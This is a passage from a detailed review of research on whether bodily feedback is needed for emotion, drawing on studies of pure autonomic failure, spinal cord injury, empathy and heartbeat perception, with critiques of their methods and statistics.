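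### A body that moves but does not react

Pure autonomic failure (PAF) gradually destroys the nerve cells that carry autonomic signals on the last stretch to the organs. Patients often first see a doctor because they feel dizzy or faint when they stand up. Standing makes blood collect in the legs, and a healthy person's sympathetic nerves compensate at once by narrowing the blood vessels and speeding up the heart. In someone with PAF, blood pressure falls instead, and the brain may get too little blood.

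The same nerves normally respond to threats such as a growling dog, so in PAF stress no longer produces the usual changes in blood pressure, heart rate and skin conductance. Much of the hormonal system still works, because the release of cortisol and many other hormones is controlled by hormonal signals rather than by these nerves.

| During a fright | Complete lesion in the neck | PAF |
|---|---|---|
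| Heart rate | Rises somewhat, as the vagus slows the heart less | Barely changes |
| Sweating palms | Absent | Slight or absent |
| Tense muscles | Felt only above the lesion | Felt throughout the body |
| Breathing | Weaker, because the chest muscles are paralysed | Can quicken and deepen as usual |
| Running away | Impossible | Possible |

In PAF, unlike after a neck injury, the sensory routes through the spinal cord may be open, but they have little to carry because the heart and skin hardly change when the person is frightened. People with PAF can still have strong bodily feelings, such as when they nearly faint on standing up, but they have lost the part of bodily feeling that used to change with emotion.

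James came to consider changes in the internal organs most important to emotion, and PAF removes many of these changes. It spares the muscles, which Angell and Perry thought distinguish one emotion from another, as well as facial movement and breathing. If a patient with PAF still feels fear, that is therefore a problem for James's emphasis on the organs, but not for every theory that bases emotion on the body.

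The disease also has drawbacks as a test. It comes on slowly, so patients can't compare their feelings before and after a specific date, as Hohmann's men did with their injuries. Most patients are elderly, and emotions change with age in healthy people too. The failure is also not always "pure", since some patients later develop Parkinson's disease or another brain disease.

### Handgrips, mental arithmetic and "I can no longer feel sad"

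Critchley, Mathias and Dolan (2001), in *Neuroanatomical basis for first- and second-order representations of bodily states*, scanned the brains of nine patients and eight controls while they squeezed a handgrip or did mental arithmetic. They used positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow in the brain with a radioactive tracer. Neither task is emotional, but the effort raises blood pressure and heart rate in healthy people and not in people with PAF. The two groups could therefore do the same tasks while their bodies responded differently.

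The researchers wanted to test a proposal that the brain represents the state of the body at two levels. In the dorsal pons, a part of the brainstem, a basic representation helps regulate the body automatically. At a higher level, the cingulate cortex and medial parietal cortex represent how the body is changing in response to what the person is doing or experiencing. If this is right, people whose bodies never react should differ from healthy people in the activity of the pons at all times, but in the activity of these cortical areas only when a reaction would normally occur.

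The scans fitted the proposal. Activity in the pons differed between patients and controls regardless of the task, while the differences in the cingulate and medial parietal cortex depended on the task. The groups also differed in the insula, which registers bodily states. *Psychophysiology of neural, cognitive and affective integration* (Critchley, 2009) describes earlier work with healthy volunteers, in which activity in the upper part of the anterior cingulate rose with blood pressure during both kinds of effort. Critchley thought this area helped produce bodily arousal. In someone with PAF, it can still send signals for arousal, but the arousal does not follow.

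Barrett cites the same scans to support her view that these patients' feelings rest on uncorrected predictions about the body, because the regions she believes produce such predictions still became more active. The scans are compatible with this view, but they do not show what the patients felt. In addition, PET measures blood flow, and people with PAF cannot regulate blood pressure normally, so some of the difference between the groups may come from circulation.

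The questionnaires, which up to 28 patients completed, were more relevant to emotion. The researchers compared these patients with equally disabled people who had Parkinson's disease, which was sensible because any long illness can dull emotions or lower mood. The PAF patients were less anxious than the Parkinson's patients and agreed more strongly with the statement "I can no longer feel sad".

Taken literally, the statement about sadness describes a loss of feeling. A widower might agree with it and still regard his wife's death as the worst thing that ever happened to him. He might also agree because fewer things now strike him as losses. This is only one statement, and agreement with it does not distinguish between these possibilities.

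The lower anxiety scores could similarly come from weaker feeling or from a change in evaluation, but they could also result from how anxiety is measured. Anxiety questionnaires often include items on palpitations, sweating and trembling. Someone whose heart cannot race will score lower on such items even if he worries as much as ever. The study by Jasnos and Hakmiller had the same problem.

Comparing the PAF patients with Parkinson's patients also complicates the results. Parkinson's disease affects the brain and often causes anxiety in its own right, so the PAF patients may have seemed calm only by comparison. But Parkinson's can also blunt emotion, and if it did so in this group, the difference in sadness between the two groups would understate how much the PAF patients had lost. A group with a disabling illness that affects neither the brain nor the autonomic nerves, such as severe arthritis,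 would have been easier to interpret.

A smaller problem is that, in one comparison of emotionality scores, the *t* value does not match the averages printed beside it. A *t* value is the difference between two averages divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so it should be consistent with them. A reader cannot tell which figure is wrong, so the comparison is best disregarded. Critchley, Mathias and Dolan claimed only "subtle impairments" of emotional responses, which is about as much as their questionnaires can support.

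### Learning what to fear

In 2002 Critchley and colleagues turned from studying effort to studying threat. They used fear conditioning, in which a harmless stimulus comes to signal that something unpleasant is about to happen. Once people have learned this, the stimulus alone normally makes them sweat. The researchers presented some of the learned threats clearly and others without the participants consciously noticing them. They then compared the brain activity of patients with autonomic failure and healthy controls.

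*Interactions between visceral afferent signaling and stimulus processing* (Critchley and Garfinkel, 2015) reports that the patients' amygdala and the middle part of their insula responded more weakly to the threats. The amygdala is a small structure in the temporal lobe that helps animals and people learn what is dangerous. In the middle and right front parts of the insula, the effect of missing bodily feedback also depended on whether the person had consciously seen the threat. Critchley and Garfinkel concluded that these parts of the insula combine signals from the body with awareness of what caused them.

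The most interesting result is the weaker amygdala response, which suggests that the bodily response also affects the amygdala, and that a racing heart helps to sustain the brain's response to a threat. If the amygdala only detected a threat and then triggered the bodily response, as is commonly thought, losing that response should not affect amygdala activity. The adjusting hypothesis would predict the weaker activity, provided that it reflects how threatening the stimulus seems to the patient.

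That proviso matters because researchers usually check whether someone has learned a threat by measuring skin conductance, and this measure does not work in patients with PAF. To find out whether the patients' evaluations had weakened, one would need to know whether they expected the unpleasant event less confidently, disliked the stimulus less or were slower to avoid it. A weaker amygdala response does not answer any of these questions.

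It does not even settle whether the patients felt less afraid. Critchley and Garfinkel cite an experiment in which people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain still experienced fear after inhaling air with 35% carbon dioxide. They also warn that some of what scanners record as amygdala activity may come from nearby veins. This is a particular concern with these patients, whose blood vessels do not respond normally.

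A further difficulty is that the insula may not be intact in these patients. In *Changes in cerebral morphology consequent to peripheral autonomic denervation*, Critchley and colleagues (2003) found less grey matter in the insula and anterior cingulate cortex of 15 people with PAF. Years without normal bodily feedback may have caused these regions to shrink. Repeated falls in blood pressure might also have damaged them, or the disease might have begun to spread into the brain. Whatever the cause, a smaller insula could respond less to a threat even if the missing change in heart rate made no difference at the time.

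### Normal choices and one poor score

Critchley, Mathias and their colleagues next looked at how patients behave. *Social and motivational functioning is not critically dependent on feedback of autonomic responses* (Heims, Critchley and colleagues, 2004) starts with two groups of people who treat others badly and do poorly on tests of emotion and motivation. One group has damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the area that Damasio's patients had lost. The other has shown psychopathic traits since childhood. Both groups have unusually weak bodily responses. One explanation is that the weak responses cause the bad behaviour and poor test results, because these people do not get the unpleasant feeling that steers others away from cruelty and bad bets.

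In both groups, however, an abnormal brain could have caused the weak bodily responses and the bad behaviour separately. PAF removes the bodily responses but spares, at least at first, the parts of the brain that control behaviour, so if weak responses were enough to make people reckless or callous, people with PAF should become so.

The patients did not show the expected deficits.

| Ability | What such a test asks of the person | Patients compared with healthy people |
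|---|---|---|
| Motivational decision-making | Learn which decks of cards lose money (the Iowa Gambling Task) | Not impaired |
| Recognising facial expressions | Say which emotion a face expresses | Not impaired |
| Theory of mind | Work out what someone else believes or intends | Not impaired |
| Social cognition | Understand social situations and what is acceptable in them | Not impaired |
| Attributing emotions | Say what someone would feel in a given situation | Worse |

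Only six patients played the gambling game, and a study that small can easily miss a real deficit. Even with an unlimited number of healthy controls, testing six patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was larger than about 1.1 standard deviations. But the small sample cannot explain the gambling result, because the patients chose significantly better than the controls. The control group may have included several poor players by chance. About a fifth of healthy adults choose more often from the bad decks than from the good ones, and a few such players can lower the average of a small group. The result still makes a serious deficit in the patients unlikely.

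The patients' normal recognition of facial expressions is weaker evidence than it seems. Some theorists think that people recognise an expression partly by faintly copying it and feeling their own face move. PAF does not affect the facial muscles, so patients could still do this. A person can also learn that wide eyes and an open mouth mean fear, and apply that rule without feeling anything.

Attributing emotions is more closely related to evaluation. To say that a woman whose brakes have failed would be afraid, one has to see that she is in danger. If patients do this less well, they may be slower to see what is good or bad in a situation, as the constitutive and causal hypotheses predict. Heims and colleagues suggested instead that this test may be more sensitive than the others to a person's own feelings. On that view, people answer partly by imagining themselves in the situation and reporting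 what they would feel. A patient whose heart does not pound when he imagines the situation might then choose the wrong word, or a milder one, even though he sees the danger clearly.

The difference may also be a fluke. If five independent tests each have a 5% chance of showing a difference where none exists, the chance that at least one will do so is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

or nearly one in four. The errors did not cluster around any one emotion, such as fear, which might have given a clue to the cause. Heims and colleagues were suitably cautious and wrote that the finding "requires further validation".

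A third possibility is that the patients found the test hard for reasons unconnected with emotion. Two years later, members of the same group gave 14 people with PAF a full set of cognitive tests. Six showed some impairment, most often in speed and attention or in planning and controlling their actions. The researchers suspected that low blood pressure had reduced blood flow to the brain, although they thought that missing bodily arousal might contribute. Someone whose attention drifts will miss details in a description of another person's troubles. Testing the same patients lying down and then sitting up would help to separate these explanations, because changing position alters the blood supply to the brain but not the nerve damage.

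### Evaluations learned before the illness

Heims and colleagues suggested that falling ill late had protected the patients, not that bodily feedback is irrelevant to social life. By then the patients had spent decades learning how to treat other people, and these established responses could continue without the bodily signals that may have helped to form them. The researchers added that the responses might depend on simulated bodily states, as in Damasio's as-if loop. This is a separate explanation and has different consequences.

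Learned responses alone would explain the results on tests of faces and social understanding well, since these tests draw on a lifetime's experience. A man who learned as a boy that a certain kind of smile is mocking does not need to feel his face flush to recognise it at 65. This would also mean that he can now recognise an insult without the bodily feeling that taught him to. A defender of the causal hypothesis could accept this by claiming only that bodily feeling is needed to *acquire* evaluations. The constitutive hypothesis is harder to reconcile with it. If taking something as an insult consists in feeling the bodily upheaval, a habit that operates without the upheaval must be a cold judgement, however quickly it comes and however much it affects what he does.

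The gambling game does not fit this explanation so well, because nobody starts it with an established response to deck B. The patients had to learn during the game which decks were bad, and they did so at least as well as healthy people. They could have relied on general habits, such as giving up on something that keeps losing money, and players can often work out the decks by conscious reasoning, as noted in the earlier debate about the game. A more revealing test would be whether patients come to dread things they first met after becoming ill. Fear conditioning is a small laboratory version of that test, and the patients' brains did respond less in it. Behavioural results would be a useful addition to the scans.

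The simulation explanation fits the constitutive hypothesis better, because it allows for a substitute for the missing feeling. But that substitute depends partly on the insula, where people with PAF have less grey matter. They have lost most of the bodily response and perhaps some of the ability to simulate it. One would expect this to affect their choices, but the six patients who did the gambling task showed no sign of it. A moderately reduced insula may still be good enough for simulation.

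Both explanations predict that people who fall ill early will do worse than people who fall ill late. PAF rarely allows this comparison, but some inherited disorders come closer to doing so. People with dopamine beta-hydroxylase deficiency cannot make noradrenaline, the main chemical messenger of the sympathetic nerves, so they have never had normal sympathetic responses. They also lack noradrenaline in the brain, which could account for any emotional problems they had. But if their evaluations were normal, that would be strong evidence against the idea that late onset protects people with PAF.

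### Feeling with other people

Chauhan, Mathias and Critchley (2008), in *Autonomic contributions to empathy*, gave 15 patients the Balanced Emotional Empathy Scale, a questionnaire about how strongly people respond to the feelings of others. Despite the late onset of their condition, the patients scored lower than both younger and older controls. Age, gender, mood and disability did not account for the difference.

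They hypothesized that sharing someone's emotion involves reproducing that person's bodily state in one's own body. Critchley later gave an example from experiments with healthy people. Students rated sad faces as sadder when the pupils in the photographs were small, although none of them noticed that the researchers had altered the pupils. When other volunteers looked at sad faces with small pupils, their own pupils tended to shrink too. The students whose ratings changed most with pupil size also scored higher on an empathy questionnaire. The autonomic nervous system controls pupil size, so a person with autonomic failure may be less able to mirror a sad face in this way.

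The result is consistent with the normal scores of 2004, because someone can see that a friend is miserable and understand why, yet be less moved by it. Together the two studies suggest that autonomic failure affects sharing emotions more than recognising them. If so, the loss is mainly of feeling. Whether it extends to evaluation depends on whether the patient still thinks the friend's misery is bad and wants to do something about it. A questionnaire on being moved does not measure that very well, and how often patients comfort or help other people would be better evidence.

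The scores may also exaggerate the loss of feeling. People may judge how much a sad story moves them by their tears or a tight chest, and some of these signs weaken in autonomic failure. As Reisenzein and Stephan argued about spinal injury, people who have lost such clues may underestimate an emotion that is as strong as ever. Another explanation is social. Critchley points out that pallor and flushing help fear and anger spread from one person to another. If a patient no longer blushes or turns pale, other people may find him harder to read and respond less warmly, and over the years he may come to describe himself as someone not easily touched by others.

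The patients' diagnosis is also unclear. Chauhan and colleagues described them as having "primary" autonomic failure, a term doctors use for both PAF and multiple system atrophy, a disease that damages the brain. If the group included people with multiple system atrophy, brain damage could have lowered their empathy. Controlling for disability would not remove this effect, because equally disabled people can have very different damage.

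Late onset also explains this finding poorly. The patients had decades to learn both to sympathise with others and to read faces. If established responses protect social understanding but not empathy, empathy must depend more on the body's state at the time. That is plausible, but Heims and colleagues' explanation did not predict it, and the evidence for it is one questionnaire given to 15 people. Chauhan and colleagues called their observations early and preliminary.

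### Little new evidence since 2008

Nobody appears to have published a new experiment on emotion in PAF since then. The disease is rare, and the research depended heavily on one group. Mathias and Critchley co-wrote all the main studies, and some patients may well have taken part in more than one, so the results are not fully independent. Later discussions still rely on the old data. For example, Critchley and Garfinkel cited the conditioning study 13 years after it appeared.

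Barrett says all indications are that these patients have normal affect, meaning normal feelings of pleasantness and arousal, or impairments that are "very, very subtle". This is a fair description of their choices and social understanding, but it is too confident about their feelings. She bases it on the study by Heims and colleagues, who mostly tested what patients could do and not what they felt, and she does not mention the lower empathy scores. Also, if the people who agreed with the statement about no longer feeling sad were right about themselves, their impairment is hard to call very subtle.

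The nearest recent evidence comes from Parkinson's disease, in which autonomic responses are often weaker. Balconi, Pala and colleagues (2016), in *Facial feedback and autonomic responsiveness reflect impaired emotional processing in Parkinson's Disease*, showed emotional pictures to 20 patients and 34 healthy people and recorded their skin conductance and facial muscle activity. The patients' autonomic responses were impaired, but they rated the valence and arousal of the pictures much as the healthy people did. The PAF studies also found that judgements of emotional material were intact where the bodily response was weak. The comparison is loose, because Parkinson's disease also affects the brain and the patients had lost only part of their autonomic response. The ratings also may not reflect what the patients felt, since a person can rate a picture of a snarling dog as unpleasant because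 he knows that most people find it so.

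## 2002 to 2025: Picture ratings, threat learning and empathy after spinal injury

The earlier interview and questionnaire studies, including the one by Bermond and colleagues, relied on patients' memories. In later work, researchers showed people pictures in a laboratory and recorded their responses at the time. Several studies used the International Affective Picture System, a collection of photographs that large groups of healthy people had already rated for valence and arousal. Researchers can show everyone similar photographs and measure their heart rate and sweating as they look.

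The method has drawbacks of its own. A photograph of an attack does not put the viewer in danger, so it arouses much weaker emotion than J.W. felt in his sinking boat, and researchers could miss a loss that affects only strong emotion. They also cannot compare patients' feelings with those the same patients had before the injury.

### Rating pleasant and unpleasant pictures

Cobos, Prieto Sánchez and colleagues (2002), in *Revisiting the James versus Cannon debate on emotion*, first tested the pictures on 78 students. They then compared 19 people with spinal cord injuries to 19 healthy people similar in age, sex and education. The two groups rated the pictures similarly for valence and arousal, and the patients reported no less emotional experience than the controls. In both groups, the heart slowed more during unpleasant pictures than pleasant ones.

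The slowing of the patients' hearts adds to the evidence from their ratings, because a patient who rates a picture by what most people would think of it is unlikely to slow his heart to match. The heart usually slows briefly during close attention, so the unpleasant pictures probably did hold the patients' attention. However, the vagus nerve produces this slowing, so one of the normal bodily responses was still working when the patients rated the pictures normally.

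Similar ratings in 19 patients also don't show that the injury had no effect. With *n* people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly

2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

standard deviations. For 19 people this comes to 0.9, a difference large enough to put the average patient below about four-fifths of healthy people. If the true difference were half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call a medium effect, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three. Researchers would need 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of finding it. The result is good evidence against the large, uniform loss that Hohmann's cervical patients described, but it is compatible with a modest weakening, which is all the adjusting hypothesis requires.

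In 2005 Mack, Birbaumer and colleagues compared quadriplegic patients with healthy people and with endurance athletes. Like the patients, the athletes have low sympathetic activity at rest, but they are not paralysed and have not had a serious injury. If the patients and athletes both reacted more mildly than other people, low sympathetic activity would be a more likely explanation than disability.

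Both the athletes and the patients tended to rate pleasant pictures as less pleasant, and unpleasant ones as less unpleasant, than the controls did. The athletes had small skin conductance responses and the patients had none. Both groups' hearts slowed more than the controls' did. Mack and colleagues concluded that feedback from sympathetic activity contributes to emotion.

The arousal ratings make this conclusion doubtful, because they did not differ between the three groups. A person who no longer feels his heart race should presumably feel less activated, whatever happens to his sense of pleasant and unpleasant. The athletes' nerves were also intact, so they could feel their bodily responses. Years of hard training may have taught them to give less weight to discomfort, in which case the two groups gave mild ratings for different reasons. The brain's electrical responses to pleasant and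 unpleasant pictures were also similar across the three groups, which suggests that all three distinguished the pictures in much the same way. Mack and colleagues called the study exploratory.

### Learning that a face means pain

Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues (2006), in *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury*, used a real but minor threat. Seven patients and seven healthy people lay in a brain scanner and looked at four angry faces, two male and two female, for half a second at a time. They pressed a button to indicate the sex of each face. One face came with a painful electric shock to the upper arm on half of its appearances, while another face of the same sex was always safe. The researchers put the electrode where the patient still had normal sensation and adjusted the current until it hurt. To isolate the effect of expecting pain, they compared responses to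 the safe face with responses to the threatening face on trials without a shock.

The patients learned which face went with the shock and could say so accurately, but their bodies mostly did not respond in anticipation of it. In the healthy controls, the heart slowed after a shock and, to a lesser extent, when the threatening face appeared alone. The patients' hearts slowed more than the controls' after a shock, but only one of the seven patients showed more slowing for the threatening face than for the safe one. None of the patients showed a reliable narrowing of the blood vessels in the fingers when the threatening face appeared.

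The missing heart response is surprising because the nerve that slows the heart was working, as the response to the shock itself shows. The lesion therefore cannot simply have blocked the signal. The patients' brains seem not to have sent it, although the patients knew what the face meant. Nicotra and colleagues inferred that the brain's own mechanisms for emotional learning had changed. Some of the Iowa group's patients with frontal damage had similarly shown knowledge without the matching bodily response.

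A defender of the causal hypothesis could use this result to argue that people may need signals from the body to acquire new emotional evaluations but not to keep old ones, a possibility that the research on PAF also left open. In the study by Cobos and colleagues, the patients' heart responses did differ between unpleasant and pleasant pictures, but those patients had known for most of their lives that wounds and weapons are bad, whereas the face became a threat only in the scanner.

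But the individual patients do not fully fit this idea. The only one whose heart reacted to the threat had a complete lesion at the fourth cervical segment, the highest in the group. This patient had been injured 14 weeks earlier, whereas the others had lived with their conditions for about three years or more. The response might therefore fade with time rather than disappear when the signals are lost, but one patient is far too few to establish that.

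The brain scans suggest that the patients did react to the threat. In both groups, the threatening face activated the front of the insula and the neighbouring orbitofrontal cortex. The patients' responses were stronger than the controls' in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, in visual areas that process faces, and in the periaqueductal grey, a brainstem region that helps regulate pain. Their responses were weaker in the posterior and subgenual cingulate cortex and in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area that Damasio's patients had lost.

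Damasio's theory could accommodate the weaker response, since it links the ventromedial area to bodily signals, but the stronger ones are hard to reconcile with a purely unemotional judgement that a shock may follow. If the visual areas respond more to a threatening face than to a safe one, the person is probably paying more attention to it. Nicotra and colleagues suggested that the patients' pain system had become oversensitive. They could not tell whether the loss of spinal signals had caused this or whether the patients had become more alert to threats after their injuries, but they thought the visual response fitted the second explanation better.

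The results also differ from those of the earlier conditioning study of PAF, in which the amygdala responded less to learned threats. Here the amygdala response differed between groups only when the shock was delivered, and it was stronger in the patients. If losing bodily feedback generally weakened the amygdala's response to danger, one would expect some weakening after a high spinal injury too.

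In four of the patients, the researchers also paired a face with shocks to the leg. These patients did not feel the shocks and could not learn which face went with them, and neither their hearts nor their brains responded. So the vagus nerve does not seem to carry information about a brief skin shock past the spinal lesion to the brain, though Nicotra and colleagues accepted that it may carry information about stimulation deep in the body.

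All these findings are uncertain because each group had only seven people. A study that small is likely to detect only differences of 1.5 standard deviations or more, and small studies that do find a difference tend to exaggerate it. The patients' conditions also varied. Only three had complete lesions, and one had an inflammation of the cord that had left muscle strength intact. The researchers did not measure how afraid anyone was, or whether the patients had come to dislike the threatening face.

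### Identifying one's own emotion

In *Contribution of interoceptive information to emotional processing* (2015), Pistoia, Conson and colleagues tested 10 people with high spinal injuries and 20 healthy people. The patients recognised emotions in photographs of faces normally, but had difficulty judging their own emotional response to photographs of complex scenes that usually arouse fear or anger. Pistoia and colleagues concluded that people need to sense their internal state properly to experience these emotions at first hand.

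*Cognitive and Emotional Empathy in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Guadagni, Sarà and colleagues, 2019), a later study by some of the same researchers, describes the task in more detail. Participants chose from a set list of emotions. The patients' choices differed from those of the healthy participants, but both groups rated their responses as equally intense. The patients did not report the fainter fear or anger that Hohmann would have predicted. They seem instead to have had trouble deciding which emotion a scene aroused in them.

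Missing bodily signals could explain this if people normally use them, perhaps especially those from the muscles, to tell fear from anger. But the patients may have been right about their emotions. A man paralysed in a car crash six months earlier may feel grief at a photograph of a wreck where most people feel fear, because the scene means something different to him. To rule this out, researchers would have to ask the patients why they chose each emotion.

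The following year Lucci, Sablone and Nista (2016) published a commentary that raised several objections:

- Spinal injury often leads to depression and anxiety, which can last two years or more and alter how people respond to emotional material.
- Many patients have neuropathic pain, which comes from damage to the nervous system. About a third have both this pain and a mood disorder, and pain is closely tied to interoception.
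- Pistoia's team did not record heart rate, skin conductance or facial muscle activity during the task, so they could not link the unusual answers to missing bodily responses.
- Autonomic problems vary greatly from one patient to another.
- There was no comparison group of people who had suffered a different serious loss, such as patients who had had a breast or the prostate removed.

The objection about mood is serious because Pistoia's patients were all within a year of their injury. Still, generally low mood would not easily explain why they had trouble specifically with fear and anger, or why their intensity ratings were normal. The lack of a comparison group is perhaps a greater weakness, since any recent catastrophe could change what a frightening scene brings to mind.

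In 2010, Deady and colleagues compared 24 spinal patients with 20 people who had orthopaedic injuries and 20 young adults. The participants completed the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, on which people describe how they and someone else would feel in various situations. The spinal and orthopaedic patients did not differ on any of its measures. This is some evidence that people can still distinguish their emotions after losing most bodily sensation. But the scale is a weak test of bodily feeling because it gives more credit for naming particular emotions than for mentioning bodily sensations, so someone who no longer feels his stomach tighten would lose very few points by not mentioning it.

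Deady's team also showed the participants a series of emotionally arousing slides and tested their memory of it half an hour later. People usually remember emotional events better than neutral ones, and many researchers attribute part of this to adrenaline released during the event. Pecchinenda and colleagues suggest that losing this adrenaline signalling after a high injury can weaken the effect of emotion on long-term memory. Deady's team found no evidence of a memory impairment, though one might have appeared after a longer delay, such as a week.

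### Responding to other people

In 2008, Chauhan and colleagues found lower empathy scores in people with autonomic failure. Guadagni and colleagues expected to find something similar after spinal injury. They tested 20 patients, 18 of them with neck injuries, and 20 matched healthy people. Everyone looked at photographs of people in 20 positive, 20 neutral and 20 negative scenes. For each photograph, they judged whether the scene was positive, negative or neutral, how strong an emotion they felt about the person in it, and how calm or aroused they felt.

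The patients reported as much arousal, and as much emotion about the people in the photographs, as the healthy participants. They also judged the positive and negative scenes normally, but on average they called only 8.2 of the 20 neutral scenes neutral, compared with 11.0 for the healthy participants. On an empathy questionnaire, the patients scored higher for perspective-taking, the habit of seeing things from another person's point of view. Guadagni and colleagues inferred that the patients, lacking bodily signals, worked out the meaning of emotional scenes by reasoning instead of simulating the emotions in their own bodies.

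The neutral scenes are weak evidence for this. A "wrong" answer meant only that the person disagreed with the average rating, which the healthy participants also did for 9 of the 20 scenes. More importantly, if missing bodily feeling had weakened the patients' evaluations, they should have called more scenes neutral, but their wrong answers here came from calling neutral scenes positive or negative. The patients may also have paid less attention to detail. Pecchinenda and colleagues report that about 60% of people with spinal injuries have some cognitive impairment, and Guadagni's team, who relied on a neurological examination, accepted that they could have missed subtle problems. The patients also told their answers to an examiner who pressed the keys for them, which may have changed what they said.

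Another result from the same study is harder to dismiss: patients who had been injured longer ago reported less emotion and arousal for the positive photographs (correlations of −0.67 for both). Time since injury ranged from a month to 42 years. The negative photographs showed no such decline, although they are the more arousing ones. A defender of the as-if loop might suggest that the brain can simulate the missing bodily responses for a while and gradually loses the ability, but that loss would have to affect only pleasant emotions. People who have lived with paralysis for decades may also differ from recently injured people in many other ways.

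Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about empathy. They studied 15 people with complete thoracic injuries, all of whom had chronic pain, and 15 healthy people. Participants saw pictures of a hand touched by a syringe needle or a cotton bud and classified each picture as painful or not. Both groups were almost always right. The patients took longer than the healthy group to classify the painful pictures (942 milliseconds on average, compared with 790) but not the harmless ones. They also scored lower on the same empathy questionnaire, for both perspective-taking and concern about others.

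The patients who had found their pain more unpleasant over the previous eight months tended to report less concern for others (a correlation of about −0.6). Pain in the past week showed no such correlation. Galli and colleagues concluded that chronic pain can make people less responsive to the pain of others, and pointed out that Guadagni's team had not taken pain into account.

This is plausible, since pain draws attention to oneself. But every patient had both a spinal injury and chronic pain, so comparing them with healthy people can't separate the effects of the two. That would require a group of spinal patients without pain, or of people in pain without a spinal injury. Lost bodily signals are the less likely cause. Nine of the 15 patients had lesions at the seventh thoracic segment or below, which spare the brain's control of the heart, and empathy scores did not depend on the level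 of the lesion. Guadagni's patients had much higher lesions, though fewer complete ones, and scored better than their controls on perspective-taking.

The conflict between the studies may also come more from the healthy participants than from the patients. Galli's team appear to have scored each questionnaire item from 0 to 4, and Guadagni's team from 1 to 5. Subtracting seven points from each score on Guadagni's seven-item scales makes the two sets of results comparable.

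| Average score out of 28 | Guadagni: patients | Guadagni: controls | Galli: patients | Galli: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | 17.6 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 20.6 |
| Concern for others | 19.1 | 20.5 | 16.7 | 20.4 |

For perspective-taking, the two patient groups' scores differ by little more than a point, while the two healthy control groups' scores differ by more than six. So one study seems to show a gain and the other a loss mainly because their control groups were so different. For concern for others, by contrast, the control groups score about the same and Galli's patients score lowest, as one would expect if chronic pain reduces concern.

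Questionnaires measure how people see themselves, so a bodily measure of empathy would be useful. Galli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Scandola and others, who recorded activity in the muscle that draws the eyebrows together while people with paraplegia watched painful and harmless stimulation of other people's bodies. The muscle responded less than it did in healthy people. Paraplegia does not affect the facial muscles, so the injury cannot have weakened the response directly. Other people's pain may have affected these patients less, but they may also just have been more used to seeing injuries and medical procedures.

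### Whether a threat holds attention

Pecchinenda and colleagues propose testing whether threats capture patients' attention against their will by using tasks in which people have to ignore emotional material. In one task, participants classify a happy word printed across an angry face. The irrelevant face tends to slow them down, and emotional distractions usually interfere more than neutral ones. Pecchinenda's team think that bodily arousal sometimes makes this conflict harder to deal with and sometimes easier. They therefore expect people with high lesions to differ from people with low ones, but in 2022 they noted that nobody had yet tested this.

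The proposed experiment would have to allow for the unstable blood pressure that follows high injuries. One patient with a neck lesion had answered more slowly and made more mistakes during an arithmetic test as their blood pressure fell sharply. Slow responses alone would therefore be weak evidence about emotion. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing each patient's speed during emotional distractions with their speed during neutral ones, since low blood pressure should affect both. If an angry face slowed people with high lesions as much as it slowed others, it would be hard to argue that they judged it without feeling anything.

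### The evidence for each ability

The results are most consistent for rated intensity. None of the four laboratory studies that measured intensity or arousal found a difference between patients and healthy people. The studies by Cobos, Pistoia and Guadagni together had 49 patients and 59 controls. If no patient took part in more than one, pooling their data would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a little over half a standard deviation. However, Lucci and colleagues note that in Montoya and Schandry's 1994 study of heartbeat perception, people with spinal injuries reported less intense emotions than healthy people.

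| Ability | Evidence for a deficit | Evidence against a deficit |
|---|---|---|
| Judging valence | Mack and colleagues: milder ratings of pleasant and unpleasant pictures. Guadagni and colleagues: fewer neutral scenes called neutral | Cobos and colleagues: similar ratings. Guadagni: positive and negative scenes judged normally |
| Recognising emotions | Pistoia and colleagues: difficulty identifying their own responses to frightening and angering scenes | Pistoia: normal recognition of faces. Deady and colleagues: normal emotional awareness |
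| Learning and memory | Nicotra and colleagues: no heart response to a learned threat in six of seven patients | Nicotra: patients knew which face predicted a shock. Deady: no impairment of memory for emotional slides |
| Rated intensity or arousal | Montoya and Schandry: less intense emotions | Cobos, Mack, Pistoia and Guadagni: no difference |
| Empathy | Galli and colleagues: lower scores in patients with chronic pain. Guadagni: weaker responses to positive scenes in people injured longer ago | Guadagni: normal emotional responses to people in photographs and higher perspective-taking |

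## 1994 to 2026: Measuring and altering signals from the body

Researchers who studied spinal injury and PAF mostly used the level of the lesion or the diagnosis to estimate how much bodily feeling their patients had lost, but both are rough guides. It is more direct to measure how well people sense their bodies, or to change the signals from their bodies and see whether their emotions change.

Most attempts to measure signals from the body have used the heart, because it produces a distinct signal about once a second and an electrocardiogram can record each beat precisely.

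### Counting heartbeats

The psychologist Rainer Schandry introduced the most popular test in 1981. A participant sits quietly, without taking his pulse, and silently counts his heartbeats from one signal to the next. The researcher repeats this over several intervals, often of 25, 35 and 45 seconds, and compares the counts with the recorded beats:

score = mean over the intervals of (1 − |recorded − counted| ÷ recorded)

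If a man's heart beats 60 times and he counts 45, his score for that interval is 1 − 15/60 = 0.75. He would also score 0.75 if he counted 75, which is 15 too many.

A person can score well on this test without feeling any heartbeats. Suppose a woman knows that a resting pulse is usually about 70 beats a minute and is good at judging time. After 36 seconds, she guesses 42 beats. If her heart actually beat 45 times, she scores 0.93. Someone who felt two-thirds of his heartbeats and reported only those would score 0.67.

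In *Dissociating beliefs about heart rates and actual heart rates*, Windmann, Schonecke and colleagues (1999) separated sensing from guessing by asking 50 patients with pacemakers to count their heartbeats while a doctor changed the pacemaker's rate by remote control, without telling them. A patient who could feel his heartbeat should have counted many more beats when his heart was beating faster.

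| Pacemaker setting (beats per minute) | Actual rate | Counted rate | Average score | Patients who counted too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61 | 52 | 0.72 | 36% |
| 75 | 76 | 54 | 0.70 | 10% |
| 110 | 109 | 59 | 0.54 | 4% |

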